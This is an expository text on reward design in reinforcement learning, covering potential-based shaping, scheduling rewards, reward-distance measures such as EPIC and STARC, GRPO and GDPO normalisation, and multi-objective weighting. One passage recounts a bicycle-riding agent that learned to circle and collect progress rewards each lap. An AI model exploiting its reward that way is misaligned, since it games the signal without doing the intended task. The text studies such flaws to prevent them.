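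Adding a bonus for punctuality can change which order is best. Suppose the agent's reward is minus total completion time, plus a bonus b for every job that finishes on time. The order A B C D finishes two jobs on time, for a return of −33 + 2b, while B C A D finishes three, for a return of −37 + 3b. If b is less than 4, A B C D remains the best order. If b is more than 4, B C A D becomes the best order, and the agent no longer minimises total completion time.

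The bonus becomes potential-based shaping with γ = 1 if the potential Φ is b times the number of jobs finished on time so far, and 0 once the run is over. The agent still gets b for each job finished on time, but the total is subtracted at the end of the run. The shaping can therefore guide learning without changing the best policy. Leaving out the final subtraction would turn it back into an ordinary bonus.

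Ordinary bonuses can also reward an agent for going round in circles. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting them on each lap. Ng and colleagues trace several such "bugs" to rewards that are not potential-based. With potential-based rewards and γ = 1, an agent that moves away from the goal loses what it gained by approaching it.

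The lower-bound reward for makespan is an example of potential-based shaping. The sparse reward is minus the makespan, given at the end. If Φ is minus the lower bound until the last assignment and 0 after it, and γ = 1, the shaped reward at every step equals minus the increase in the bound. The theorem therefore guarantees that the dense and sparse rewards have the same best schedules.

A good potential can make learning much easier. Suppose Φ is the best return still available from each state. At the start of the four-job example, this is −33. Serving A first gives a reward of −8 and leaves three jobs with a best return of −25, so the shaped reward is −8 − 25 + 33 = 0. Serving D first gives a reward of −24 and leaves a best return of −17, so the shaped reward is −24 − 17 + 33 = −8. The agent learns immediately that starting with D wastes eight hours. If we already knew these values, we wouldn't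 need to train an agent, but an estimate of them can still be useful.

The guarantee has conditions:

- The γ in the formula has to be the one the agent uses. Burdett and Corry print the formula without γ, which is correct only for γ = 1, although their experiments cover discount factors from 0.1 to 1. Without it, an agent that discounts also receives a share of 1 − γ of the potential for every step it spends in a state, so it gains by lingering where the potential is high.
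- The task has to go on forever or end in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. If runs stop at a fixed time in states with different potentials, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can favour some policies.
- In the original theorem, the potential depends only on the state and does not change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards or guidance as the agent learns, and for these the original guarantee is not enough.

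Researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that vary with time. They have also tried to convert any extra reward into a potential-based one, but according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, later work showed that this conversion can still change the optimal policy.

### One objective, different policies

The theorem is about optimal policies, which agents on large problems usually don't reach, so two rewards with the same best schedule can still train different policies. In *ReSched*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the flexible job shop with three rewards for makespan. The first was the lower-bound reward, the second replaced the lower bound with an estimated mean, and the third was the change in the makespan so far. The agents trained on small synthetic problems with 10 jobs and 5 machines. The table shows the percentage by which their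 makespans exceeded those of reference solutions.

| Reward | Small synthetic problems | Larger synthetic problems | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 12.25 | 3.09 | 9.56 |
| Estimated mean | 12.56 | 3.015 | 9.83 |
| Change in makespan | 13.05 | 2.24 | 12.19 |

The change-in-makespan reward did best on the larger synthetic problems and worst on the benchmarks. The gap was widest on the Brandimarte benchmark set, where it scored 15.35% against 9.08% for the lower bound. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the synthetic problems.

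Some of these differences could be luck, because training involves random choices. Xiao and colleagues trained the lower-bound agent with four random seeds, and its benchmark average ranged from 9.56% to 10.27%. The difference between the lower bound and the estimated mean is well within that range. The 12.19% is well outside it, so the benchmark result probably reflects the reward, although a single figure for each reward is weak evidence. The advantage on larger synthetic problems is less certain, because the four seeds ranged from 2.59% to 3.46% and 2.24% is just outside that range.

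The timing of the penalties may explain the difference. In the saw and sander example, one reward gave most of the penalty for a bad first choice at the end, while the other gave most of it immediately. Discounting could add to this effect, because Xiao and colleagues normally use γ = 0.99, which reduces the weight of late penalties. They tested γ = 1 only with the lower-bound reward, and the benchmark average went from 9.78% to 10.24%, a change not much larger than the variation between seeds.

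Lo Bianco and colleagues also compared two rewards for one objective, though less formally. The first gave the agent minus a case's cycle time when the case was complete. They report that this was ineffective in early experiments, without giving figures, and attribute the failure to sparse and delayed rewards. Another reason may be that the agent could avoid a penalty by leaving a case unfinished when the seven-day training run ended, unless cases still open at that point were penalized separately. The second reward is dense and also removes this way of avoiding the penalty, because it penalizes every open case as time passes.

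Lo Bianco and colleagues tested an agent trained with the second reward in five simulated workplaces built from event logs. They compared it with a rule that gives each activity to the employee who is fastest at it on average. The agent reduced average cycle time from 5.8 to 5.4 hours and from 7.0 to 6.3 hours in two simulations of loan applications, and from 24.5 to 23.5 hours in a university office. In the other two workplaces, the differences were not statistically significant. These results show that the second reward works, but not how much of its improvement over the first came from its density.

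Burdett and Corry found that changing the reward made very little difference. They tested three rewards on 18 flexible job shop problems: the change in makespan, the current makespan and the share of completed operations. The results were so similar that they reported them for only one reward. However, their program kept the best schedule found during 20,000 training runs, rather than the schedule the final policy would produce. A search that does this can find good schedules even if the reward guides it poorly, so the similar results are weak evidence that the learned policies were alike.

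### Does a reward for short waits also serve makespan?

In *Learning to Schedule Job-Shop Problems*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent to minimise makespan, but the reward they gave it at each unit of time was minus the number of waiting jobs. They chose this over a reward based on the final makespan because of the credit assignment problem. They say that fewer waiting jobs are "strongly associated" with a shorter makespan, citing a scheduling textbook.

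They penalize the number of waiting jobs over time and use γ = 1, so the return is minus total waiting time. Each operation in their job shop has a fixed machine and processing time, so total waiting time again differs from total completion time only by a constant. Less waiting often shortens the makespan too, but a schedule can also reduce total waiting time by delaying the last job so that several others wait slightly less.

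The saw and sander example shows that the two objectives can conflict:

| | Total waiting time | Makespan |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 7 | 11 |
| Y first | 3 | 13 |

If X goes first, Y waits two hours for the saw and five for the sander. If Y goes first, the only wait is X's three hours for the saw, but X's long sanding step starts three hours later. No schedule has less than three hours of waiting or a makespan below 11 hours, so an agent that learned the waiting reward perfectly would put Y first, even though putting X first gives the shortest makespan.

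Training on this reward still produced a useful scheduler. On 100 random problems like those in training, Park and colleagues' agent produced makespans averaging 14.7% above the optimum, while most of the dispatching rules they tested were more than 20% above it. On public benchmarks, the agent's average error ranged from 12.6% to 20.9%, and it usually matched or beat the best of the rules. They did not train the same agent on a makespan reward, so it is unclear whether the benefit of easier learning from the dense waiting reward outweighed the harm of aiming at a different objective.

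They also suggest that adding a final reward for flow time, the time a job spends in the shop, would adapt the agent to other goals. But if all jobs are there from the start, total flow time equals total completion time, which their agent was already training to minimise.

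## When two reward functions ask for the same behaviour

Two objectives with different names, such as flow time and completion time, can encourage the same behaviour. Reward functions with similar values can also encourage opposite behaviour. Suppose one reward function gives 0.01 for each job that finishes on time and another gives −0.01. They differ by at most 0.02 on any job, but the first encourages finishing on time and the second encourages finishing late. A third reward function that gives 10 for each on-time job encourages the same behaviour as the first, even though their values are far apart. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore reject the plain numerical difference between rewards as a measure of their similarity.

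### Changes that preserve the ranking of policies

Skalse and colleagues state exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, for a given environment with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. It must be possible to turn one into the other by some combination of these changes:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding potential-based shaping
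- moving reward between the possible next states of an action, so that the action's expected reward stays the same.

The rewards for total completion time and total waiting time differ by potential-based shaping, with γ = 1. If the potential is minus the total processing time of all unfinished jobs, it rises by p when the machine finishes a job that takes p hours. This increase equals the difference between the two rewards.

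As an example of the third change, suppose a job takes either two or four hours, with equal probability. A reward of −2 for the short outcome and −4 for the long one has the same expected value as −3 for both, so replacing one with the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. But if 80% of these jobs start taking four hours, the first reward averages −3.6 while the second stays at −3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that used to be equivalent can have any expected rewards at all.

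Two reward functions can also share an optimal policy and rank the other policies differently. In the four-job example, C A B D has the lowest priority-weighted completion time whether job C has a priority of 4 or 10. The two priorities disagree about other orders:

| Order | Total if C's priority is 4 | Total if C's priority is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| C A B D | 53 | 83 |
| A C B D | 56 | 98 |
| C D B A | 61 | 91 |

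The difference between the last two rows could affect an agent only if it fails to find the best order.

It also limits what an observer can learn. Someone who sees the workshop run C A B D every day cannot tell whether C's priority is 4 or 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* calls this partial identifiability, and shows that a scheduler who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. If the scheduler makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a known formula, an observer can use the frequencies of the mistakes to learn about the sizes of the rewards. With unlimited data, these frequencies determine the reward function up to shaping and moving reward between next states.

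### EPIC, step by step

Most pairs of candidate rewards are neither equivalent nor opposite, so a measure of how far apart they are would help. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They believe it was the first to compare reward functions without training a policy.

The first step puts each reward function into a canonical form, which removes any shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both random, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states. The canonical reward is

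C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

Shaping with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from both R(s, a, s′) and m(s), so the Φ(s) terms cancel when the formula subtracts m(s). The Φ(s′) terms cancel in a similar way, and the m̄ term cancels the remaining constant.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions. The designer chooses how likely each transition is to be in this set, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect the correlation. The third step turns the correlation into a distance between 0 and 1:

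D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Consider an agent on a chain of three positions. It starts at position 1, and at each step it stays or moves one place. The discount factor is 0.5. A reward function called Goal gives 3 for every step that ends at position 3, and 0 otherwise. Another, called Copy, doubles Goal and adds shaping with potentials of 0, 2 and 4 for the three positions. Its rewards look nothing like Goal's:

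| Copy | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | Average m(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| From 2 | −2 | −1 | 6 | 1 |
| From 3 | −4 | −3 | 4 | −1 |

The average m̄ is 1. The canonical reward for going from 1 to 3 is 8 + 0.5 × (−1) − 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 4. Every row of the canonical form is −2, −2 and 4. Every row of Goal's canonical form is −1, −1 and 2, which is half of that, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

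The next table compares Goal with Copy and three other reward functions, weighting all nine pairs of positions equally. Progress gives 0, 1 or 2 for a step that ends at position 1, 2 or 3 respectively. Middle gives 3 for a step that ends at position 2.

| Reward function | Canonical reward (to 1, 2, 3) | Correlation with Goal | EPIC distance | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | −2, −2, 4 | 1 | 0 | Go to 3 and stay |
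| Progress | −1, 0, 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | Go to 3 and stay |
| Middle | −1, 2, −1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | Go to 2 and stay |
| Minus Goal | 1, 1, −2 | −1 | 1 | Keep away from 3 |

Progress has the same optimal policy as Goal, but its EPIC distance from Goal is 0.26. If something blocked the way to position 3, an agent trained on Progress would go to position 2, while an agent trained on Goal would have no reason to prefer 2 to 1. EPIC is designed to include such differences, because it compares rewards across all environments with the same states and actions. For the same reason, it counts the jump from 1 to 3, which the agent cannot make in this chain.

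### What the regret bound promises

Regret is the return an agent gives up, as measured by one reward function R₁, by following the optimal policy for another. Gleave and colleagues prove that it is at most

16K‖R₁‖₂D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the rewards, and K accounts for transitions that the optimal policies use more often than they occur in the coverage distribution. As D approaches 0, the regret must also approach 0, even in an untested environment, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies use there.

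At larger distances the bound is very loose. For Goal and Middle the bound is at least 432, but an agent starting at position 1 can lose at most 3, because its return under Goal is always between 0 and 3.

### How EPIC did in experiments

In one of Gleave and colleagues' small grid worlds, two reward functions called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour to avoid a large penalty. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27. In another test, where a point moves along a line, the EPIC distances between equivalent rewards were below 0.001. A simpler method, which correlates the total returns of whole runs, gave one equivalent pair a distance of 0.56, because shaping shifts the return by an amount that depends on where the run starts.

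They also tested whether the distance predicts how well training will go. They trained an agent to get round a wall to a goal, using reward functions that four algorithms had learned from data. The table gives each reward function's EPIC distance from the true reward, computed on transitions from a policy that moves at random, and the average true return over nine training runs. The changed maze has its wall in a different place.

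| Reward used in training | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, version 1 | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, version 2 | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

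The distance separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones in both mazes, although four rewards is a small sample. Gleave and colleagues designed another reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, so the distance is tiny, but an agent trained on Mirage goes straight there. When they added transitions from an expert policy, which often gets round the wall, the distance rose to 0.397. Choosing the coverage distribution well therefore requires some idea of where a trained agent might go.

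### STARC and the case against EPIC

Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, object that EPIC's bound compares the regret with the size of the rewards rather than with the range of returns that policies can achieve. A reward function can assign large rewards to transitions that never happen, which makes ‖R₁‖₂ large even if the agent has very little to gain or lose.

If Goal and Minus Goal in the chain both give an extra reward of 100 for jumping directly from position 1 to position 3, their EPIC distance falls from 1 to about 0.05. The agent cannot jump, so the two still rank all policies in opposite orders. Yet their distance is now much smaller than that between Goal and Progress, whose optimal policies are the same. Leaving the jump out of the coverage distribution would not be enough to correct the distance, because the canonical form still averages over it.

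EPIC can also give a positive distance to reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, only one action in one state earns any reward. One reward function gives 1 if the action leads to the first state and a small positive amount if it leads to the second, and the other reverses these. Under both functions, the best policies are those that take the action most, but the EPIC distance between the functions is positive.

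Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). One version picks any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and computes V(s), the expected return from each state under that policy. It then replaces each reward with the average of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the next states the action can really lead to. This removes shaping, differences that average out, and rewards for impossible transitions. Dividing by the overall size of the result removes scale, and the last step measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. In the example with the impossible jump, the 100 disappears and the two rewards come out as exact opposites.

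A STARC distance is zero if and only if the two reward functions rank all policies identically. When regret is measured as a share of the range of achievable returns, a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy looks acceptable under one reward but does real harm under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both guarantees agrees with theirs up to constant factors, and they call this "essentially a complete answer". That seems too strong to me in practice, since the constants depend on the environment and could be large.

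They compared distances on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD (a 2022 variant that accounts for how the environment works) and 0.856 for the STARC version above. In a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 instead of 0 for a shaped copy of the true reward, and 1.71 instead of 2 for its exact opposite. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but a designer could not have told from the 0.90 that the copy was equivalent.

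EPIC and STARC serve partly different purposes. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC gets its stronger guarantee by fixing the environment. It is therefore more useful for a workshop that will keep its machines and its mix of jobs, though EPIC gives some information about a workshop that might change. Researchers still use EPIC. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), for instance, uses it to score predicted rewards by their distance from the true ones.

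*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) introduces SRRD, a distance between reward functions for data that cover few of the possible pairs of states. For example, a grid of 100 cells has 10,000 pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. If the data contain rewards only for those moves, EPIC's averages are unreliable and shaping no longer cancels. SRRD averages mostly over moves that follow one another in the data, and adds terms to cancel the remaining shaping.

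Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD by trying to identify which agent a reward function came from, using the most similar known reward functions. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons. With hand-written rewards for the game StarCraft II, SRRD was right 76.5% of the time and EPIC 67.4%. SRRD's lead was clearest on hand-written rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately shaped. They left out STARC because estimating V can take about as much computing as training a policy, which these distances are supposed to avoid.

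### Equivalent rewards can differ in how well agents learn

None of these distances measures how easily an agent can learn from a reward. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid world and found 5,000 with the optimal policy they wanted. They trained an agent on each of the 5,000 for 10,000 steps, and how often its preferred action matched that policy varied widely from one reward function to another.

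The difference can be large even between rewards that rank all policies identically. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal, and one reward function gives 1 on arrival while another gives −1 for every step. If it arrives after T steps, the returns are

γᵀ⁻¹ and −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

The penalty is a rescaled and shifted version of the goal reward, so the STARC distance between them is 0. Yet Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 proof that a simple learning algorithm whose estimates all start at zero can need exponentially many steps with the goal reward, but only polynomially many with the penalty. The agent wanders at random until it first reaches the goal when it has only the goal reward, whereas with the penalty it learns to avoid what it has already tried. The penalty also led to faster learning in their own test on a chain of 60 states.

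*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them after seeing the results of training. In one run, the model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. After equal amounts of training, the best reward function produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The success rates alone don't show whether the worst function rewarded the wrong behaviour or was too hard to learn from.

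### Comparing the policies themselves

To take ease of learning into account, designers can train an agent on each reward function and compare what the agents do. The simplest measure is how often the agents choose different actions in the same state, but the result depends on which states the designers check. With the four jobs, for example, shortest first and Smith's rule disagree on two of the three real choices in the states that shortest first passes through, because Smith's rule would start job C both at opening time and at hour 2. In the states that Smith's rule passes through, they disagree only on the first choice. The measure also counts different but equally good actions as a disagreement, and gives a trivial difference the same weight as a disastrous one.

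Another approach compares the transitions the policies make. It weights each transition by the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ times the probability that the policy makes that transition at step t. The expected return is the sum of the rewards multiplied by these weights, so the same weights work for any reward function. On the chain, the policies for Goal and Middle both begin by moving from 1 to 2, with a weight of 1. Goal's policy then moves to 3 (weight 0.5) and stays there (total weight 0.5), while Middle's stays at 2 (total weight 1).

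| | Return under Goal | Return under Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal's policy | 3 | 3 |
| Middle's policy | 0 | 6 |

Half of each policy's total weight is on the same first move. Middle's policy loses all of the possible gain under Goal, but Goal's policy loses only half under Middle. Cross-evaluation shows this asymmetry, which a symmetric distance such as EPIC cannot. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses a similar loss, called the best-response distance, and classes it as a weak measure because only the best action has to match.

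Trained policies also depend on how well the training went. Gleave and colleagues note that a good reward function looks bad if the algorithm fails to optimise it. Xiao and colleagues found that agents trained on the same reward differed across four random seeds, so a difference between agents trained on two rewards means little unless it is larger than the difference between seeds.

An agent can also behave correctly with the wrong reward function. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent whose reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its policy looks perfect, but if A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C instead of B.

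## Combining several objectives in one agent

A workshop owner who cares about both short completion times and punctuality has to get both into one reward function. The usual method is to multiply each reward by a weight and add up the results:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ.

Scalarisation turns several objectives into one number, and linear scalarisation does this with a weighted sum. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* why linear scalarisation needs no special algorithm. The expected return of the combined reward is the same weighted sum of the separate expected returns, so the agent faces an ordinary task with a single reward.

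### Units and scales act as weights

Let F be total completion time and T total tardiness. In the four-job example, the order A B C D has F = 33 and T = 11, while D B A C has F = 42 and T = 8. If both objectives have a weight of 1, A B C D is better because its weighted sum is lower (44 versus 50). If the software records completion times in hours but tardiness in minutes, the sums become 33 + 660 = 693 and 42 + 480 = 522, and D B A C is better. The weights are still 1, but an hour of tardiness now counts 60 times as much as an hour of completion time.

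Dividing each objective by its best possible value gets rid of the units, but it brings in weights of its own:

| Objectives, each divided by its best value | A B C D | D B A C |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time and tardiness | 33/33 + 11/8 = **2.38** | 42/33 + 8/8 = **2.27** |
| Waiting time and tardiness | 17/17 + 11/8 = **2.38** | 26/17 + 8/8 = **2.53** |

Used alone, completion time and waiting time give the same ranking of orders. After the division, an hour of completion time counts 1/33 and an hour of waiting counts 1/17, and this difference in weight changes which order ranks first.

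If a reward is a nonlinear function of its objective, the objective's effective weight also depends on how well the agent is already doing on it. Hengel, Wagner and Ruskowski, in *A Dynamic Multi-objective Scheduling Approach for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a scheduler with a weight of 0.1 on energy and 0.9 on lateness. Their lateness reward is 1/(L + 1), where L is the total lateness. The first unit of lateness lowers this reward by 0.5 and the eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01, so the 0.9 weight is a poor guide to how much energy the agent will spend to finish a job sooner. They describe the usual search for weights as "semi-blind".

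### Normalising rewards for language models

Developers who train language models face the same problem when they use one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. A common training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model write several responses to one question. It adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages that response.

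*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that this procedure loses information. Suppose the model writes two responses, and each response can earn two rewards, each 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better response earns both rewards in the second case. The paper's method, also called GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them, then rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions. Before the rescaling, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41.

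They also say that GDPO preserves differences between three responses that each have a total reward of 1, where two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. This is wrong when the rewards have equal weights, because each response's two normalised rewards are exact opposites. They cancel, so every advantage is zero, as under GRPO.

GDPO also weights rewards implicitly, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a reward that few responses earn. Suppose that in a group of 16 responses, eight are correct and only one is short enough. Being short then raises a response's score by 4, and being correct raises it by about 1.9.

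In the experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. On a benchmark of calls to software tools, a small model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. These figures are averages over five training runs. A GRPO variant that only drops the division by the standard deviation never learned the format.

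The mathematics experiments rewarded the model for answering correctly and for using at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
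| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Liu and colleagues first tried to favour correctness by lowering the weight on the length reward. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers were too long, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to the model maximising the easier reward first, almost regardless of the weights. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers, so the model could no longer earn it with wrong ones. After this change, the weights had more predictable effects.

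Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information while reasoning.

### An order that no weighted sum chooses

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if it cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Three of the 24 possible orders of the four jobs are Pareto-optimal for F and T. The last column gives the weighted sum λF + (1 − λ)T for each order.

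| Order | F | T | λF + (1 − λ)T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | 33 | 11 | 11 + 22λ |
| B C A D | 37 | 10 | 10 + 27λ |
| D B A C | 42 | 8 | 8 + 34λ |

D B A C has the lowest combined score when λ is below 1/4, and A B C D has the lowest when λ is above 1/4. At exactly 1/4 they both score 16.5, while B C A D scores 16.75. B C A D beats A B C D only if λ is below 1/5 and beats D B A C only if λ is above 2/7, so it never beats both. A manager who slowly raised λ in search of a compromise would therefore see the schedule switch directly from D B A C to A B C D.

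Roijers and colleagues call the set of policies that score highest under some weighting the convex hull, and the set of all Pareto-optimal policies the Pareto front. B C A D is on the front but not on the hull. In their example, a mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner might prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies every client, even though no weighting gives it the highest score.

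Minimising F subject to T being at most 10 selects B C A D. But the owner could instead choose the order at random each morning, using A B C D with probability 5/9 and D B A C with probability 4/9. Average completion time would then be 37 hours and average tardiness 9.67, which is better than B C A D. No single day would be better, because tardiness is 11 on some days and completion time is 42 on the others.

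Choosing at random among policies on the convex hull can match or beat every other policy on average. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the full Pareto front is needed only if the scalarisation may be non-linear and the policy must not involve chance. They give medical treatment as an example where a random choice may be inappropriate.

### Average outcomes and single runs

Whether the random mixture is better than B C A D depends on when the objectives are combined. Let G be the list of returns for each objective from one run, and let u be the function that turns G into a single score.

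- Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the goal is to maximise u(E[G]), the score of the average outcome.
- Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the goal is to maximise E[u(G)], the average score of the outcomes.

These are equal for a weighted sum, but not for a limit of 10 hours on tardiness. The mixture's average tardiness of 9.67 hours is within the limit, but five in nine runs exceed it.

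Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, suggest that SER suits a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average performance, while ESR suits a patient who will go through a treatment only once. They add a third criterion, which scores the rewards at each step and adds up the scores. It suits harms that happen in a single moment, such as injuries in a collision, because many light bumps do not add up to the harm of one violent crash.

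The criteria were compared on an invented work rota. Every day for 30 days, three employees each take one of three tasks involving toxic substances. An employee's dose is (1 − skill) times the task's toxicity, plus noise. The skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the toxicities are 70, 25 and 10. The score drops steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

- With ESR, the employees swapped tasks so that everyone's monthly dose stayed near 400, although some daily doses were too high.
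- With SER, the two skilled employees rotated and stayed under the monthly limit, at the expense of the least skilled one.
- With step-by-step scoring, everyone mostly stayed on the task that matched their skill.

The step-by-step rota keeps the most skilled employee's expected dose at 17.5 a day, under the daily limit, but this adds up to 525 over the month. When Mertens and colleagues combined all three criteria, the least skilled employee did the most toxic task even more often than under SER. They used three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so the algorithms may account for some of the differences.

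### Constraints

A constraint says how much of one objective is enough, for example "minimise F subject to T ≤ 10". The standard way to train an agent on it is to add a Lagrange multiplier μ, which is a price for exceeding the limit:

L = F + μ(T − 10), with μ ≥ 0.

The agent minimises L while the training program adjusts the price after each batch of runs:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(T − 10)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while tardiness is over the limit and falls while it is under. For the three Pareto-optimal orders, L is 33 + μ for A B C D, 37 for B C A D and 42 − 2μ for D B A C. If μ is below 3, the agent prefers A B C D, which breaks the limit, so the price goes up. If μ is above 3, it prefers D B A C, which is well within the limit, so the price comes down. At μ = 3 these two orders tie at 36, and B C A D still costs 37. The method is a weighted sum that adjusts its own weights,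 so it misses B C A D as well.

This does not matter if the limit applies to average tardiness. Using A B C D two-thirds of the time and D B A C one-third gives an average tardiness of exactly 10 and an average completion time of 36, an hour better than B C A D. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that the optimal policies for a constrained goal may all be random, whereas a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. With the reward at μ = 3, every mixture of the two orders is optimal, including those that break the limit.

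If the limit applies to every run, the designer can instead add a large fixed penalty when tardiness passes 10 hours. The best order is then B C A D, but the agent has to keep track of the total tardiness so far. Constraints also fail when no order can meet them. With a limit of 7 hours, μ would keep rising, and the agent would end up minimising tardiness alone.

### Strict ranking

A designer can also rank the objectives, so that a lower one matters only when policies tie on everything above it. Ranking tardiness above completion time gives the schedule D B A C, and the reverse ranking gives A B C D. Ranking the number of late jobs first and completion time second gives B C A D, which ties with C B A D at one late job but has a lower completion time.

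Ranking works well here because the number of late jobs takes only a few values, so ties are common. If the top objective is finely measured, ties are rare and the lower objectives almost never affect the choice. A scheduler that put total tardiness first would add a week to every other job's completion time to make one job a minute less late.

A weighted sum can reproduce the best choice under a ranking if the top objective has a large enough weight. *VSPO* (2026) gives the condition for a finite set of options. Suppose each option i has a score y(i) on the top objective and x(i) on the lower one, both to be made large, and i* is the best option under the ranking. Then i* also maximises x + αy if

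α > (x(i) − x(i*)) / (y(i*) − y(i))

for every option i that is worse than i* on y and better on x. With tardiness on top, the largest of these ratios is (42 − 33)/(11 − 8) = 3, so any α above 3 gives D B A C. Another set of jobs could need a much larger α.

A ranked reward is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write scientific ideas and checks them against five primary and four secondary criteria. Under the paper's formula, an idea that meets at least four primary criteria scores one point for each primary criterion it meets. Any other idea scores one point for each criterion it meets, primary or secondary. An idea that meets all nine criteria therefore scores 5, while one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary ones scores 7. If the training code follows this formula, it rewards the second idea more, even though that idea fails two of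 the criteria that are supposed to come first.

### Non-linear scalarisation

Other scoring functions can select a compromise directly. The Tchebycheff function measures how far each objective is from an ideal value, multiplies by the weights, and takes the largest result. Using the best possible values of F and T as the ideal, the cost is

max(w(F − 33), (1 − w)(T − 8)),

plus a very small multiple of the sum of the two terms. The table uses w = 1/4 and leaves out the small extra.

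| Policy | Cost of the average outcome (SER) | Average cost over runs (ESR) |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| B C A D | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D B A C | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| A B C D with probability 5/9, D B A C with 4/9 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

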